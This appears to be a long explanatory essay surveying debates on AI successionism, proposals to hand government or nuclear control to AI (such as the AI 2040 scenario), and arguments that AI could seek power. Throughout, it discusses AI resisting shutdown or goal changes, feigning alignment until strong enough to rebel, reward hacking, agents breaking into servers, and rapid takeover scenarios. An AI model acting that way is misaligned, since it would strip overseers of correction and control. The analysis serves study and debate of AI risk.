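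Some people hope to avoid the choice by merging with AI. Alexander is confident that this will not happen by default. He notes that surgeons could implant swords in people's arms, but nobody wants that. Merging with AI would also mean rewiring so much of your brain that it might no longer be yours. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program alone. Now the human adds nothing, and Alexander expects the same to become true of the human part of a cyborg.

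### Heirs for a doomed species

Lavazza and Vilaça make a much weaker proposal. They think humans have great intrinsic value and we should try to prevent our extinction. But if climate change or an incurable virus were going to kill everyone anyway, they would want us to leave robot heirs behind. The robots would learn to imitate particular people, as the robot Klara learns to imitate a sick girl in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Even someone who hates the idea of replacement could agree, since the alternative is a world with no people.

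Their most surprising claim is that the robots would be worth having even if they were not conscious. Such robots could treat one another well and preserve human culture. They might also restart life from simple chemicals and eventually produce conscious beings again.

Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, objects that this accepts extinction too quickly, and that the money might do more good if spent on prevention. He also doubts that unconscious successors would be worth much. He thinks few of us would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker who writes a great novel that nobody will ever consciously read. A world of brilliant but unconscious game-playing programs seems empty for the same reason.

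*That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (Lavazza and Vilaça, 2024) replies that the proposed successors are an insurance policy, and that people can work on preventing extinction at the same time. Lavazza and Vilaça do not want anyone to hasten extinction. They also suggest hybrid successors containing living, lab-grown human brain tissue, which might have a better chance of being conscious. Their reply answers the complaint that they have given up on humanity, but not Erler's doubt about value. Most of what they hope for from unconscious robots depends on those robots bringing consciousness back, and nobody knows how likely that is.

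People disagree so much about which human qualities AI successors should have that Lavazza and Vilaça would let a machine-learning algorithm choose. The philosopher Walter Glannon doubted that this would produce beings superior to fallible humans. In their reply, *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction*, Lavazza and Vilaça agree that machine learning can't guarantee better successors, since it would still rely on human ideas of what is good. Somebody would also have to tell the algorithm what counts as a good choice, and people would disagree about that too.

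### What would make a successor acceptable?

Alexander takes a middle position. He can imagine AIs and cyborgs that settle the galaxy, argue about politics, make art we couldn't understand and remember humans fondly. He can also imagine a paperclip-making AI that kills everyone, feels nothing and has no interest in art. He would be fairly content with the first future and horrified by the second, and he expects something in between.

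He would therefore want a successor to be conscious. He would be happier if it consisted of many distinct individuals, and millions of copies of one model might be more like a hive than a nation. He would also want it to care about art, philosophy and science for their own sake, but training an AI ruthlessly towards a single goal might remove such interests. Even if it met these conditions, he would be most willing to accept a successor that did not want to replace us by force.

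Alexander argues that none of this will appear by default. The work needed to make a successor we could be proud of is the same work needed before we could trust an AI to decide humanity's fate. On this view, successionists have as much reason as anyone to worry about what kind of AI the companies are building.

Samuel rejects the idea that humans should make way for something more valuable, because value is "always value to someone", and "we're valuable to us". This is a good answer to Faggella's argument about passing the torch. If things are valuable only to someone, there is no neutral standard for judging that humans should be replaced. But Samuel's argument doesn't show that AIs have no value, since a conscious AI's life could be valuable to the AI.

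Samuel also thinks the usual defence of humanity is too timid. She quotes Pope Leo's call to "remain profoundly human" and replies that humans have never stayed the same. For example, farming changed what our ancestors ate, which reshaped our jaws. She wants a new humanism that distinguishes the changes to our species we should welcome from those we should refuse.

That is harder than opposing extinction, because a long series of small changes could produce descendants as strange to us as any machine. A sensible first question is whether the people affected choose each change and live to enjoy it. A biologist Samuel met after the New York symposium wanted to put AI in charge of merging humans with machines, then let it direct its own evolution and ours. He said only a select group of people would make it through.

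## Should people hand control to an AI they trust?

Someone who finds succession repugnant may still want an AI in charge. Humans survive a handover, and its supporters usually expect them to live far better than they do now. People also choose a handover, unlike a takeover, but even a free choice may be impossible to reverse. The Roman Republic traditionally appointed dictators for six months at most. When Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC, his term had no end date, and a group of senators assassinated him to remove him from power.

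Researchers often call handing control to an AI a "handoff". In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI, distinguishes two kinds. People hand over trust when they rely on an AI not to betray them, though it could. They hand over decisions when they let the AI act without asking. A bank whose AI writes all its security software has handed over trust, even if managers approve every change, because the AI could hide a back door in the code. An airline that lets an AI set ticket prices has handed over decisions, but it needs little trust because anyone can see the prices and the airline can switch the system off.

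### From guardian to god

Scott Alexander's essay "Against Against Handover", published in autumn 2026, describes several forms a handover of control to AI might take. Parekh lists five: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God.

The first name refers to the Turkish army, which saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic and overthrew several governments before returning power to civilians. A guardian AI modeled on it would leave ordinary politics alone and step in only when politicians broke the basic rules. People could dismiss it unless it treated its own dismissal as a breach of those rules.

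Voters could replace an AI president by choosing somebody else only if soldiers and officials obeyed the winner, as they do today. If most of the officials were copies of that AI, voters would be relying on the president's goodwill. Members of a parliament of AIs could check one another, but this would offer little protection if one company had trained them all.

Philosophers use the term "night-watchman state" for a state that only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. An AI in that role would leave people free to run most of their lives. But to prevent all violence, it would have to be stronger than any army, so nobody could remove it by force. That would make it harder to remove than an AI president, even though it would have fewer duties.

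Teslo quotes Alexander as saying that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". He suggests asking it to arrange the world as it sees fit. Teslo thinks, with some hesitation, that this is the version Alexander favours. Such a handover would end only if the AI ended it. But Alexander's claim applies only if people have established that the AI is fully aligned. Someone who doubts they ever could can agree with him and still oppose every handover that anyone is likely to propose.

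### The handover in *AI 2040*

The most concrete plan, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, came out a few months earlier. It is a scenario in which people delay superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040, and the project offers it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on 9 July that Kokotajlo's group thought people could delay superintelligence but did not think they could prevent it.

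In the scenario, the United States and China track down nearly all the world's AI chips and let each other inspect the data centres that use them. In the mid-2030s they stop development at AIs about as capable as the best human experts. They keep these AIs in guarded buildings and have them work on misalignment. Around 2040, when people are very certain that the problem is solved, they hand AIs what Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Presidents and party leaders keep the "policy layer", which covers day-to-day decisions. But an AI controls the nuclear missiles and would refuse to launch them if someone attempted a coup and ordered an attack.

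The review *Plan A by AI 2040* remarks that the scenario's authors seem careful not to say that the handover would be wise, and *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* calls it the most speculative part of the scenario. One team member was more direct when replying to readers under the announcement *AI 2040 Plan A*, writing that by the time of the epilogue, which deals with superintelligence and the settlement of space, "we should mostly be handing off to the AIs". The same person admitted that making AIs good enough at philosophy for this might be very difficult.

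Until 2040, people could still turn back. The two countries build their new data centres within easy reach of each other's armies, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia, so that the computers will be destroyed if the deal collapses. After the handover, the AIs have the final say over the weapons people would need to force a reversal. An aligned AI might return the weapons on request, but people would most want them back from a misaligned one, which would refuse.

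*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that the AIs might also give up power without being asked, either because they had finished a limited job or because they realised that they could not go further without becoming untrustworthy. The post therefore recommends keeping human institutions in place. One commenter thought this would not be enough, because people who only review an AI's proposals gradually lose the ability to produce their own, so a parliament could keep meeting for decades without knowing how to run the country.

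### The case for handing over

Supporters of handover argue first that an aligned superintelligence would decide better than we do. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, that they compare it to a driverless car, arguing that once statistics show the car is safer, it makes sense for people to drive much less. The comparison works well for medicine and air traffic control, where we can count deaths. It works less well for government, because a passenger still chooses the destination, and much of politics is disagreement about which goals to pursue.

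An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends handing control to AIs that reflect carefully on philosophy, since they would be more likely to answer moral questions correctly and less likely to commit an enormous wrong. To the objection that this would disenfranchise humans, the author replies that carrying on as we are would disenfranchise far more beings, and more seriously. Presumably these include future people and perhaps digital minds. They have no vote now, but they would have none under the AI either, and rulers have often justified taking power by claiming to act for people who could not speak for themselves.

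The argument from rivalry is stronger. Alexander points out that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, until 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A treaty on AI would probably break down eventually too. He describes deal-breaking and nuclear war as "problems with misaligned humans doing bad things", which a trustworthy AI in charge of the weapons could prevent.

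Suppose, for illustration, that under human control there is a 0.5% chance each year of a war or plague that ends civilisation. The risk adds up to about 10% over 21 years and about 63% over 200 years. Handing power to an AI that would remove this risk, but had a 10% chance of being secretly hostile, would then be the safer choice over any period longer than about 21 years. The same calculation can also favour waiting. A ten-year delay would carry about a 5% risk of catastrophe, which would be worth taking if the extra research cut the chance of a hostile AI from 10% to less than about 5%. *AI 2040* makes this kind of bet on waiting. The calculation leaves out the value of governing ourselves.

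Supporters add that the alternative may be extinction or dictatorship. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the two endings of Kokotajlo's previous scenario, in which either everyone dies or power is permanently concentrated. Mowshowitz dislikes handover but thinks every other plan for a world with superintelligence is either worse or too unstable to last. One plan he considers is computer scientist Boaz Barak's proposal to keep humans in control by using well-behaved AIs to monitor the others and stay ahead of them. The plan needs a limit on how fast AI advances, and Barak does not know a good way to set one.

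Mowshowitz himself concludes that people should not build superintelligent AI. If they can avoid building it, the argument for handover as the lesser evil fails. *AI 2040* takes a ban seriously but says that even a well-run one would plausibly collapse within about a decade and start another race.

### Teslo's case against

Teslo doubts that anyone could ever confirm that an AI was benevolent. We judge human candidates by their records, but an AI that wanted power would have every reason to behave perfectly until it gained power. *AI 2040* proposes spending years on tests and, if all went well, replacing today's AIs with a more mathematical kind whose good behaviour people could prove. That is a serious answer, but nobody has built such an AI. Alexander would require people to determine "to our own satisfaction" that the AI is aligned, but they could be satisfied that it is aligned when it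 isn't.

She also asks where most of humanity would get to consent. Even a worldwide referendum would only partly solve this. If 60% of eight billion people were in favour, more than three billion would get a ruler they had not wanted. Their grandchildren might also have no way to change the arrangement, as they could by amending an ordinary constitution.

Teslo also thinks democracy would have little meaning in a civilisation "whose direction is no longer ours to decide". The best reply to her is the division into two layers, since voters would still choose governments, and governments would still set taxes and run schools. But somebody has to decide which layer a question belongs to. If a parliament voted by a large majority to take back the missiles, its members might call this policy, while the AI might classify it as the sort of coup it was there to stop.

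Teslo's last worry is what people would do all day and whether they would still be useful to one another. Mills reports that Elon Musk expects humans to become "like pet Labradors", which is close to what Butler predicted in 1863. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026), another essay against handover, describes a friend of the author's who gets Claude to work on a speedrun of *Pokémon Blue*, a game he has never speedrun. A couple of days later he has a new world record, but it is hard to say what he has achieved.

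People will weigh this loss differently. A parent whose child has an incurable disease might gladly give up a share in steering civilisation, particularly since most people's share is tiny. Still, hundreds of millions of people with tiny shares can together remove a bad government, and a handover might permanently take away that power. Parekh would rather have billions of AIs working for eight billion people than one or two in charge. That would keep power spread out, though it would not by itself stop the rivalries that make handover attractive.

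### The quarrel of November 2026

Mills's article, published on 25 November, brought the argument into the news. Mills reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. People familiar with internal discussions said some employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, "and in many cases should", hand over authority. The article also mentioned an old company slide, made public in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". A spokesperson responded that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

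Mills set these views against recent remarks by Anthropic's competitors. Sam Altman of OpenAI said earlier that month, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, adds that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference, but Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance* attributes the phrase to Amodei. These critics had commercial reasons to make Anthropic look sinister. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' to AI* (2026) carried a photograph of Amodei at the stock exchange for Anthropic's flotation, taken on 19 November, six days before the article.

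Amodei replied the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". In his view, the article had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He supports much of this automation of tasks, but would slow or stop it where it threatened severe job losses or where AI was building its successors without enough human supervision. He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying that they talk about human control while building much the same products.

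The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. Some of them fit his distinction easily. When he said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, he could have been talking about tasks. But a passage in his 2024 essay fits badly, because it describes a possible economy in which AI systems share out resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans", and deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. He offered this as one possibility and said that the AIs might derive their judgements from human values.

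The distinction also applies only to decisions, but people can place a great deal of trust in an AI by automating tasks. Anthropic says Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September. Claude has no formal authority there, but the company now depends on it to work honestly.

Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for the project of replacing human workers with machines. The same is true of the internet, but Lovely points out that Amodei himself expects AI to change society far more than ordinary inventions do.

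On 5 December Williams wrote that he did not believe the denial. He thinks that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have expressed such support much more explicitly. He also says that the idea is mainstream in effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good, and that the movement has a lot of influence at Anthropic. The last two reasons are better evidence about the company than about Amodei's own beliefs. Mowshowitz, who opposes handover, found that the denial matched all of Amodei's public statements that he knew of or that Opus, one of Anthropic's own models, could identify. The closest thing to a counterexample he found was the 2023 slide, which he doubts had full corporate approval.

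It is also unclear how many people hold the view. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Mills that it was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, but added that people don't always think it is good. The alignment researcher Jan Leike rejects Ball's claim that there is a "silent consensus". Williams reports that Teslo puts support at 30–40% of the AI safety community and higher inside the companies, but this is one observer's estimate, not a poll result. For a poll to be useful, pollsters would have to ask separately about a guardian that only controls nuclear weapons and a god that controls everything, since many people might accept the first and reject the second. They would also have to distinguish people who want a handover from those who merely expect one.

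Companies can hand a lot of control to AI even if no one there thinks they should. The safety lab Apollo Research wants governments to learn quickly when this is happening, through reports on how much of their AI development companies have already automated.

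## Why might an AI try to gain power over humans?

People who want a handover would give an AI power on purpose. The older fear is that an AI would take power that nobody had offered it. The usual argument for this has four steps:

1. People will build AI systems that are very good at pursuing goals, because such systems are useful.
2. Training will leave some of these systems with goals that nobody intended.
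3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and harder to achieve if someone switches the system off or changes its goal.
4. A capable system with an unintended goal would therefore have reason to take control away from humans, who might otherwise get in its way.

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) lists a very similar argument first. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), contrasts a power-seeking AI with a nuclear accident. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas a power-seeking AI would work against the people trying to contain it.

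### From a chess robot to superintelligence

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He imagined a robot built only to play chess. It could not win games while switched off, so unless its designers took special care, it would resist being turned off. It would also try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire more resources. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", though no designer would have put them there. The robot could arrive at them just by working out which actions led to more wins.

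In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom set out two ideas. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI whose programmers want it to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, but would not convince it that it ought to win, or to reduce poverty instead. Instrumental convergence is the idea that a few means are useful "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom listed self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

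Keeping one's present goals is the least obvious item. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains it with Bostrom's paperclip-making AI. If someone changed its goal to having as few paperclips as possible, the world would probably end up with fewer paperclips. That would be a disaster by the AI's current goal, so it has reason to prevent the change. This could make it harder for developers to correct an AI's goals after switching it on.

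Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) added that one AI might get so far ahead that nobody could stop it, and that a misaligned AI might behave well until it was strong enough to rebel, which Teslo also fears. Without something like these additions, instrumental convergence implies only that AI systems would want more power, not that they would manage to take over.

### Goals nobody intended

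Developers train an AI system by rewarding some behaviour and adjusting the system so that it earns more reward. If the reward differs from what the developers want, the system may satisfy their instructions in a way that defeats the purpose. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls this specification gaming.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) collects several examples of programs earning rewards in unintended ways. One program was rewarded for having few visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see them. Another was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on how high the top of the red brick was when it let go, so it turned the brick on its end and dropped it.

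A system can also learn the wrong goal from a sensible reward. Researchers trained a program to open chests with keys, and it learned to value collecting keys as well. When they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Someone who watched only its training would have seen it opening chests as intended and noticed no problem.

These programs were simple and their mistakes were harmless. They are good evidence that training can produce unintended goals, but collecting keys is a very different goal from ruling the world. The argument also requires a reason to think that many different unintended goals would all lead an AI to seek power.

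### Counting the goals that favour more options

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) looked for a mathematical reason why an AI might seek power. In a small example, an AI can go left, which switches it off for good, or right, to a junction where it can settle permanently in room A, B or C. Its goal is a ranking of these four outcomes from best to worst, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible rankings.

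| Place the goal ranks highest | Best first move | Number of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Left | 6 |
| Room A | Right | 6 |
| Room B | Right | 6 |
| Room C | Right | 6 |

Going right is best under 18 of the 24 goals, so an AI given one of them at random would have a 75% chance of doing better by avoiding the off switch, even though none of the goals gives survival any special importance. With 99 rooms on the right, the chance would be 99%.

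Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose that each place is worth a random amount between 0 and 1. Being off is then worth 1/2 on average. At the junction the AI can choose the best of three rooms, which is worth 3/4 on average, so the junction gives it more power. The general formula is:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

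Here s is the position, V*(s) is the greatest total reward the agent can collect from there, and R(s) is the reward for already being there, which the agent can no longer affect. E is the average over possible goals. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

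The theorems cover much larger worlds. Any goal can be shuffled so that the same rewards go to different places. Roughly, if one move leads to a copy of everything another offers, and perhaps more, at least as many of the shuffled goals favour the first move as the second. Turner and colleagues apply a related result to the video game *Pac-Man*. Running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings. Most possible goals in the game therefore favour staying alive, although most of them have nothing to do with its usual score.

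However, gaining more power is not always worthwhile. Turner and colleagues also describe a small world where moving to the more powerful position is best for only a third of goals, because it is a detour for the rest.

The proofs also make the strong assumptions that the agent always finds the best plan and that it can see everything relevant in a world with a finite number of states. Real AI systems make mistakes and see only part of what is going on. More importantly, the proofs count every shuffled goal equally, while developers try to choose good ones. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and caution that they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

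Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), no longer requires perfect plans. It covers a wide range of decision-makers that someone could direct toward different outcomes by changing a setting, such as the reward. But it predicts power-seeking in trained systems only insofar as they pursue the reward used in training. The key-collecting program did not do that, so the prediction does not cover cases like it, which are one of the main reasons to expect unintended goals.

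### Carlsmith's 5%

Carlsmith, then working for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the probability that the whole argument is true. He divided it into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each one a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI systems that make plans, understand what power is good for, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy | 65% | 65% |
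| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some that are in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

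Carlsmith gave premise 3 a low figure because he hoped that ordinary testing would catch many problems and that companies would be afraid to release systems they couldn't trust. He was also unsure how often an AI would manage to pretend to be safe. As for premise 5, a trillion dollars in damage is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost. A disaster that size would be terrible, but far short of humans losing control of the planet, and it would give governments a powerful reason to act.

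Changing a single premise can move the answer a long way:

| Change | New product |
|---|---|
| Premise 1 rises from 65% to 100% | 7.9% |
| Premise 3 rises from 40% to 80% | 10.3% |
| Premise 3 falls from 40% to 10% | 1.3% |
| Premise 5 rises from 40% to 90% | 11.6% |
| Premise 6 falls from 95% to 10% | 0.5% |

The last row shows roughly how the calculation might look to a successionist who expected even rebellious AIs to create a wonderful future. Companies now build and sell AI agents, so many people would also raise the probabilities of the first two premises. Setting both to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives 9.9%.

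In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, but he gave only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises account for the change. He had never trusted the exact number much. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, multiplying them gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

The method may bias the result. People rarely assign any premise a probability of 100%, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to make its conclusion look less likely. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises were false, and Carlsmith thought he should probably add a percentage point or two to his estimate for that. On the other hand, he noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

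### Useful is not the same as worth any price

Thorstad argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not show that AI systems will seek so much power that humanity would permanently lose control, which is the claim that a prediction of catastrophe needs. He thinks that arguments about AI often slide from the claim that power would be useful to the claim that AI systems will seek it, and then to this much stronger claim. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

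Misalignment comes in degrees, so it is not enough on its own to make an AI catastrophic. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. A misaligned AI would be catastrophic only if it hardly minded disempowering humanity, or cared enough about something else that it was willing to do so anyway.

Thorstad doubts that training will produce such extreme goals in systems that have learned from a vast amount of human writing. He tested an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI told to cure cancer quickly gives everyone tumours so it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already far from the best available, whether it would do this. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

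This is decent evidence that modern AI would not misunderstand the order the way Russell describes. It is much weaker evidence about what an AI would do, because someone can explain why fraud is wrong and still commit it. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company's servers in the summer of 2026 could presumably have explained why they shouldn't do it.

Thorstad's best objection to the theorems modifies the example with the rooms. Suppose developers replace the off state with ten rooms, which he calls Dreamland, where the AI can only count sheep and can never leave. Ten of the 13 places the AI could end up are now in Dreamland, so a random goal has about a 77% chance of favouring it. If this way of counting is a good guide to behaviour, developers can make AI safer by adding more of these rooms. If it is absurd, because any clever AI would see that counting sheep forever is much like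 being off, then the original count was not a good guide either.

A defender of the theorems could say that the goals people actually give to AI systems, such as making money or curing diseases, all go badly in Dreamland. This reply is sensible, but it relies on knowing something about which goals are likely, so the argument no longer depends mainly on the counting.

Thorstad also asks us to imagine someone deciding whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her. Shuffling a kind person's values would often produce a robber. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most of the shuffled values favour a crime. But the longer list doesn't make a kind person any more dangerous, because people don't acquire their values at random. AI training isn't random either, though it is less well understood than raising a child.

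Thorstad's criticisms don't show that a powerful AI would be safe, because the danger could be real even if the best-known arguments for it are bad.

### When would taking over be worth the risk?

Tarsney finds "a non-trivial grain of truth" in instrumental convergence, and his version does not depend on how AI systems are trained. He considers an agent with random preferences about outcomes. If one choice offers everything another does plus something extra, the agent is more likely to make that choice. If the extra options improve its prospects in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to make it. Survival usually meets at least the weaker condition, because an agent that stays alive can do nothing and still get roughly what would have happened after its death.

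Most real choices are harder, because they add some options and remove others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One choice lets the agent rule out any outcome it likes, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that would be happy with all but one of the outcomes should make the first choice, which makes it certain to be happy, while the second gives it only a 5/6 chance. An agent that wants only one outcome should make the second choice, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Without knowing something about the agent's preferences, we can't rank the choices by power in a way that predicts what it will do.

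Tarsney points out that near-absolute power is different, because an agent that could bring about almost any outcome would be in an excellent position whatever it wanted. He concludes that instrumental convergence predicts a good deal about AI systems that have a realistic chance of dominating the world, and much less about systems that have many strong rivals. He doesn't claim that AI goals will be random, and he leaves open how hard it will be to align AI systems. But he adds that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be enough to worry about.

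Gaining power also takes effort and resources, which can make it a poor way to reach a goal. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives the example of looking for romance. Taking over the universe would probably help her find a good one if she could do it effortlessly, but it would be so difficult and take so many resources that she doesn't consider it. The same is true of nearly everything people want. Taking over would presumably be easier for a superintelligent AI, but Grace asks how much easier it would have to be before it became the best plan for most goals.

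Whether an AI would gain by attempting a takeover depends on its chance of success and on how much of what it wants it could get lawfully. Suppose it could get 90% by obeying the law, 100% after a successful takeover and nothing after a failed one. It would do better to attempt a takeover only if the chance of success was above 90%. An AI that wants a tidy warehouse has little reason to try, because it can probably have one without taking over. If obeying the law gave an AI just 10% of what it wanted, any chance of success above 10% would be enough. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible is in a position like this, because people use steel for other things.

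An AI also has less reason to seek power if its goal has a short deadline. Someone trying to win a timed chess game doesn't stop to build up a fortune to invest in playing better. Grace thinks customers may have little use for AI systems with goals that stretch over centuries, although training might produce such goals by accident.

### Would AI systems pursue goals that hard?

Grace describes a range of systems between a thermostat and a perfect maximiser. The thermostat has a goal of sorts but will never take over a power station to achieve it. The maximiser would seize every worthwhile opportunity to control the temperature, and might end up owning a mining empire. She calls everything short of the maximiser a "pseudo-agent", including people. Such a system could work hard to make Walmart profitable in roughly the way people do, with detailed plans and forecasts, but without ever considering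 whether to manipulate everyone's brains.

Grace also doubts that the market will push AI all the way towards maximising. Companies want systems that get results without nasty surprises, and many employers prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. One reader of her essay replied that competition would favour the more ruthless system, since an AI trying to be the best possible investor would make more money than one trying to behave like a human investor.

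Grace wrote this three months before ChatGPT was released. She suggested that if the pressure towards goals is weak, most of the demand might be for systems such as the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to change anything in the world. Companies have since put enormous effort into agents, which counts against that possibility but doesn't refute her main point, because an agent can work on a task for days and still be nothing like a maximiser.

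Her most provocative objection is that the same argument would imply that companies threaten human survival. Companies pursue profit, which is not the same as human welfare, they seek money and influence, and they can do things that no individual could. They cause plenty of harm, but few people expect them to wipe us out.

One reply is that companies are made of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or quit, and who need clean air as much as their customers do. Grace accepts that such differences may exist, but says the argument about AI then has to include them. That seems right, and it would make the argument more useful. A company staffed entirely by copies of one AI would lack some important checks on its behaviour, whether or not the AI was a perfect maximiser.

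### Are near-misses in training safe?

Developers are unlikely to give an AI exactly the values they want, so it matters a lot what happens if they come close. Grace is fairly hopeful, arguing that people's values already differ and that leaving the future to an AI whose values fell within the human range would be no worse, on average, than leaving it to strangers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued years earlier that human value is fragile. If an AI had all of our values except a dislike of boredom, it might fill the future with the same perfect moment, repeated forever. Grace replies that a human face is fragile in the same sense, because it looks very wrong without a nose, yet software trained on many photographs of faces almost never leaves the nose out. A person writing a list of human values might forget the dislike of boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the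 nose. She makes an exception for an AI that understood its situation and only pretended to have the right values, since its real values could be almost anything.

Values are harder to check than faces, though. Anyone can see that a nose is missing, but an AI whose goal is for people to flourish might behave for years exactly like one whose goal is for them to look satisfied.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares press this point in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by comparing training with evolution, which favoured ancestors who left more descendants. A taste for sweet things helped our ancestors do this when sweet things were mostly fruit and honey. Later, people invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. They also invented contraception. Our ancestors' behaviour would not have revealed whether they wanted sweetness or energy, because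 they could not get one without the other.

Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a small error that makes no difference in training could make an enormous difference once an AI had far more options. They imagine a chatbot trained to delight its users. While it is weak, the best way to do this is to be helpful. If it became superintelligent, it might prefer artificial conversation partners that were easier to delight, and have no further use for people. Developers could not count on learning from the mistake, because a system strong enough to kill everyone might do so the first time it failed.

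The philosopher Will MacAskill, reviewing the book, found the comparison with evolution weak. Evolution had no foresight and was not trying to make us care about our genes, whereas AI developers can choose what a system learns from, test it in invented situations and retrain it when they dislike the results. The comparison is also less gloomy than it sounds, since most people still want children and love the ones they have. Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, complained that its case relies on AI making a sudden leap in ability, an assumption Yudkowsky and Soares do too little to defend. If AI improves more gradually, developers should see smaller versions of the problem while they can still correct it.

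Thorstad adds that wide experience narrows the range of mistakes an AI is likely to make. A system that has read about nearly every human activity is less likely to confuse keys with chests than a program that knows only those two things. But developers can't safely let an AI practise having the power to overthrow them, so its training will always leave out the situation that matters most. Almost nobody grows up with a real chance to rule the world either, and the people who have had that chance have a mixed record.

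## How could humans lose control, and what could prevent it?

An AI with a reason to take power would still need a way to get it, and people would have to fail to stop it. There are three main accounts of how humans could lose control, and only the first requires an AI that wants power. In the first, AI improves too quickly for anyone to keep up. In the second, people slowly become unnecessary to the economy, culture and the state. In the third, a few people seize power using AI that does exactly what they tell it.

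### A rapid takeover

The best-known account of the fast route is *AI 2027*, a story that Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) wrote as a forecast. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain trains its AI to help with AI research, and each version helps build a better one. *AI 2027* measures the effect with a multiplier, where 1.5 means that researchers make as much progress on algorithms in a week as they would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier reaches 4 when the AI codes better than any human, 25 when it does AI research better than any human, and 2,000 with superintelligence.

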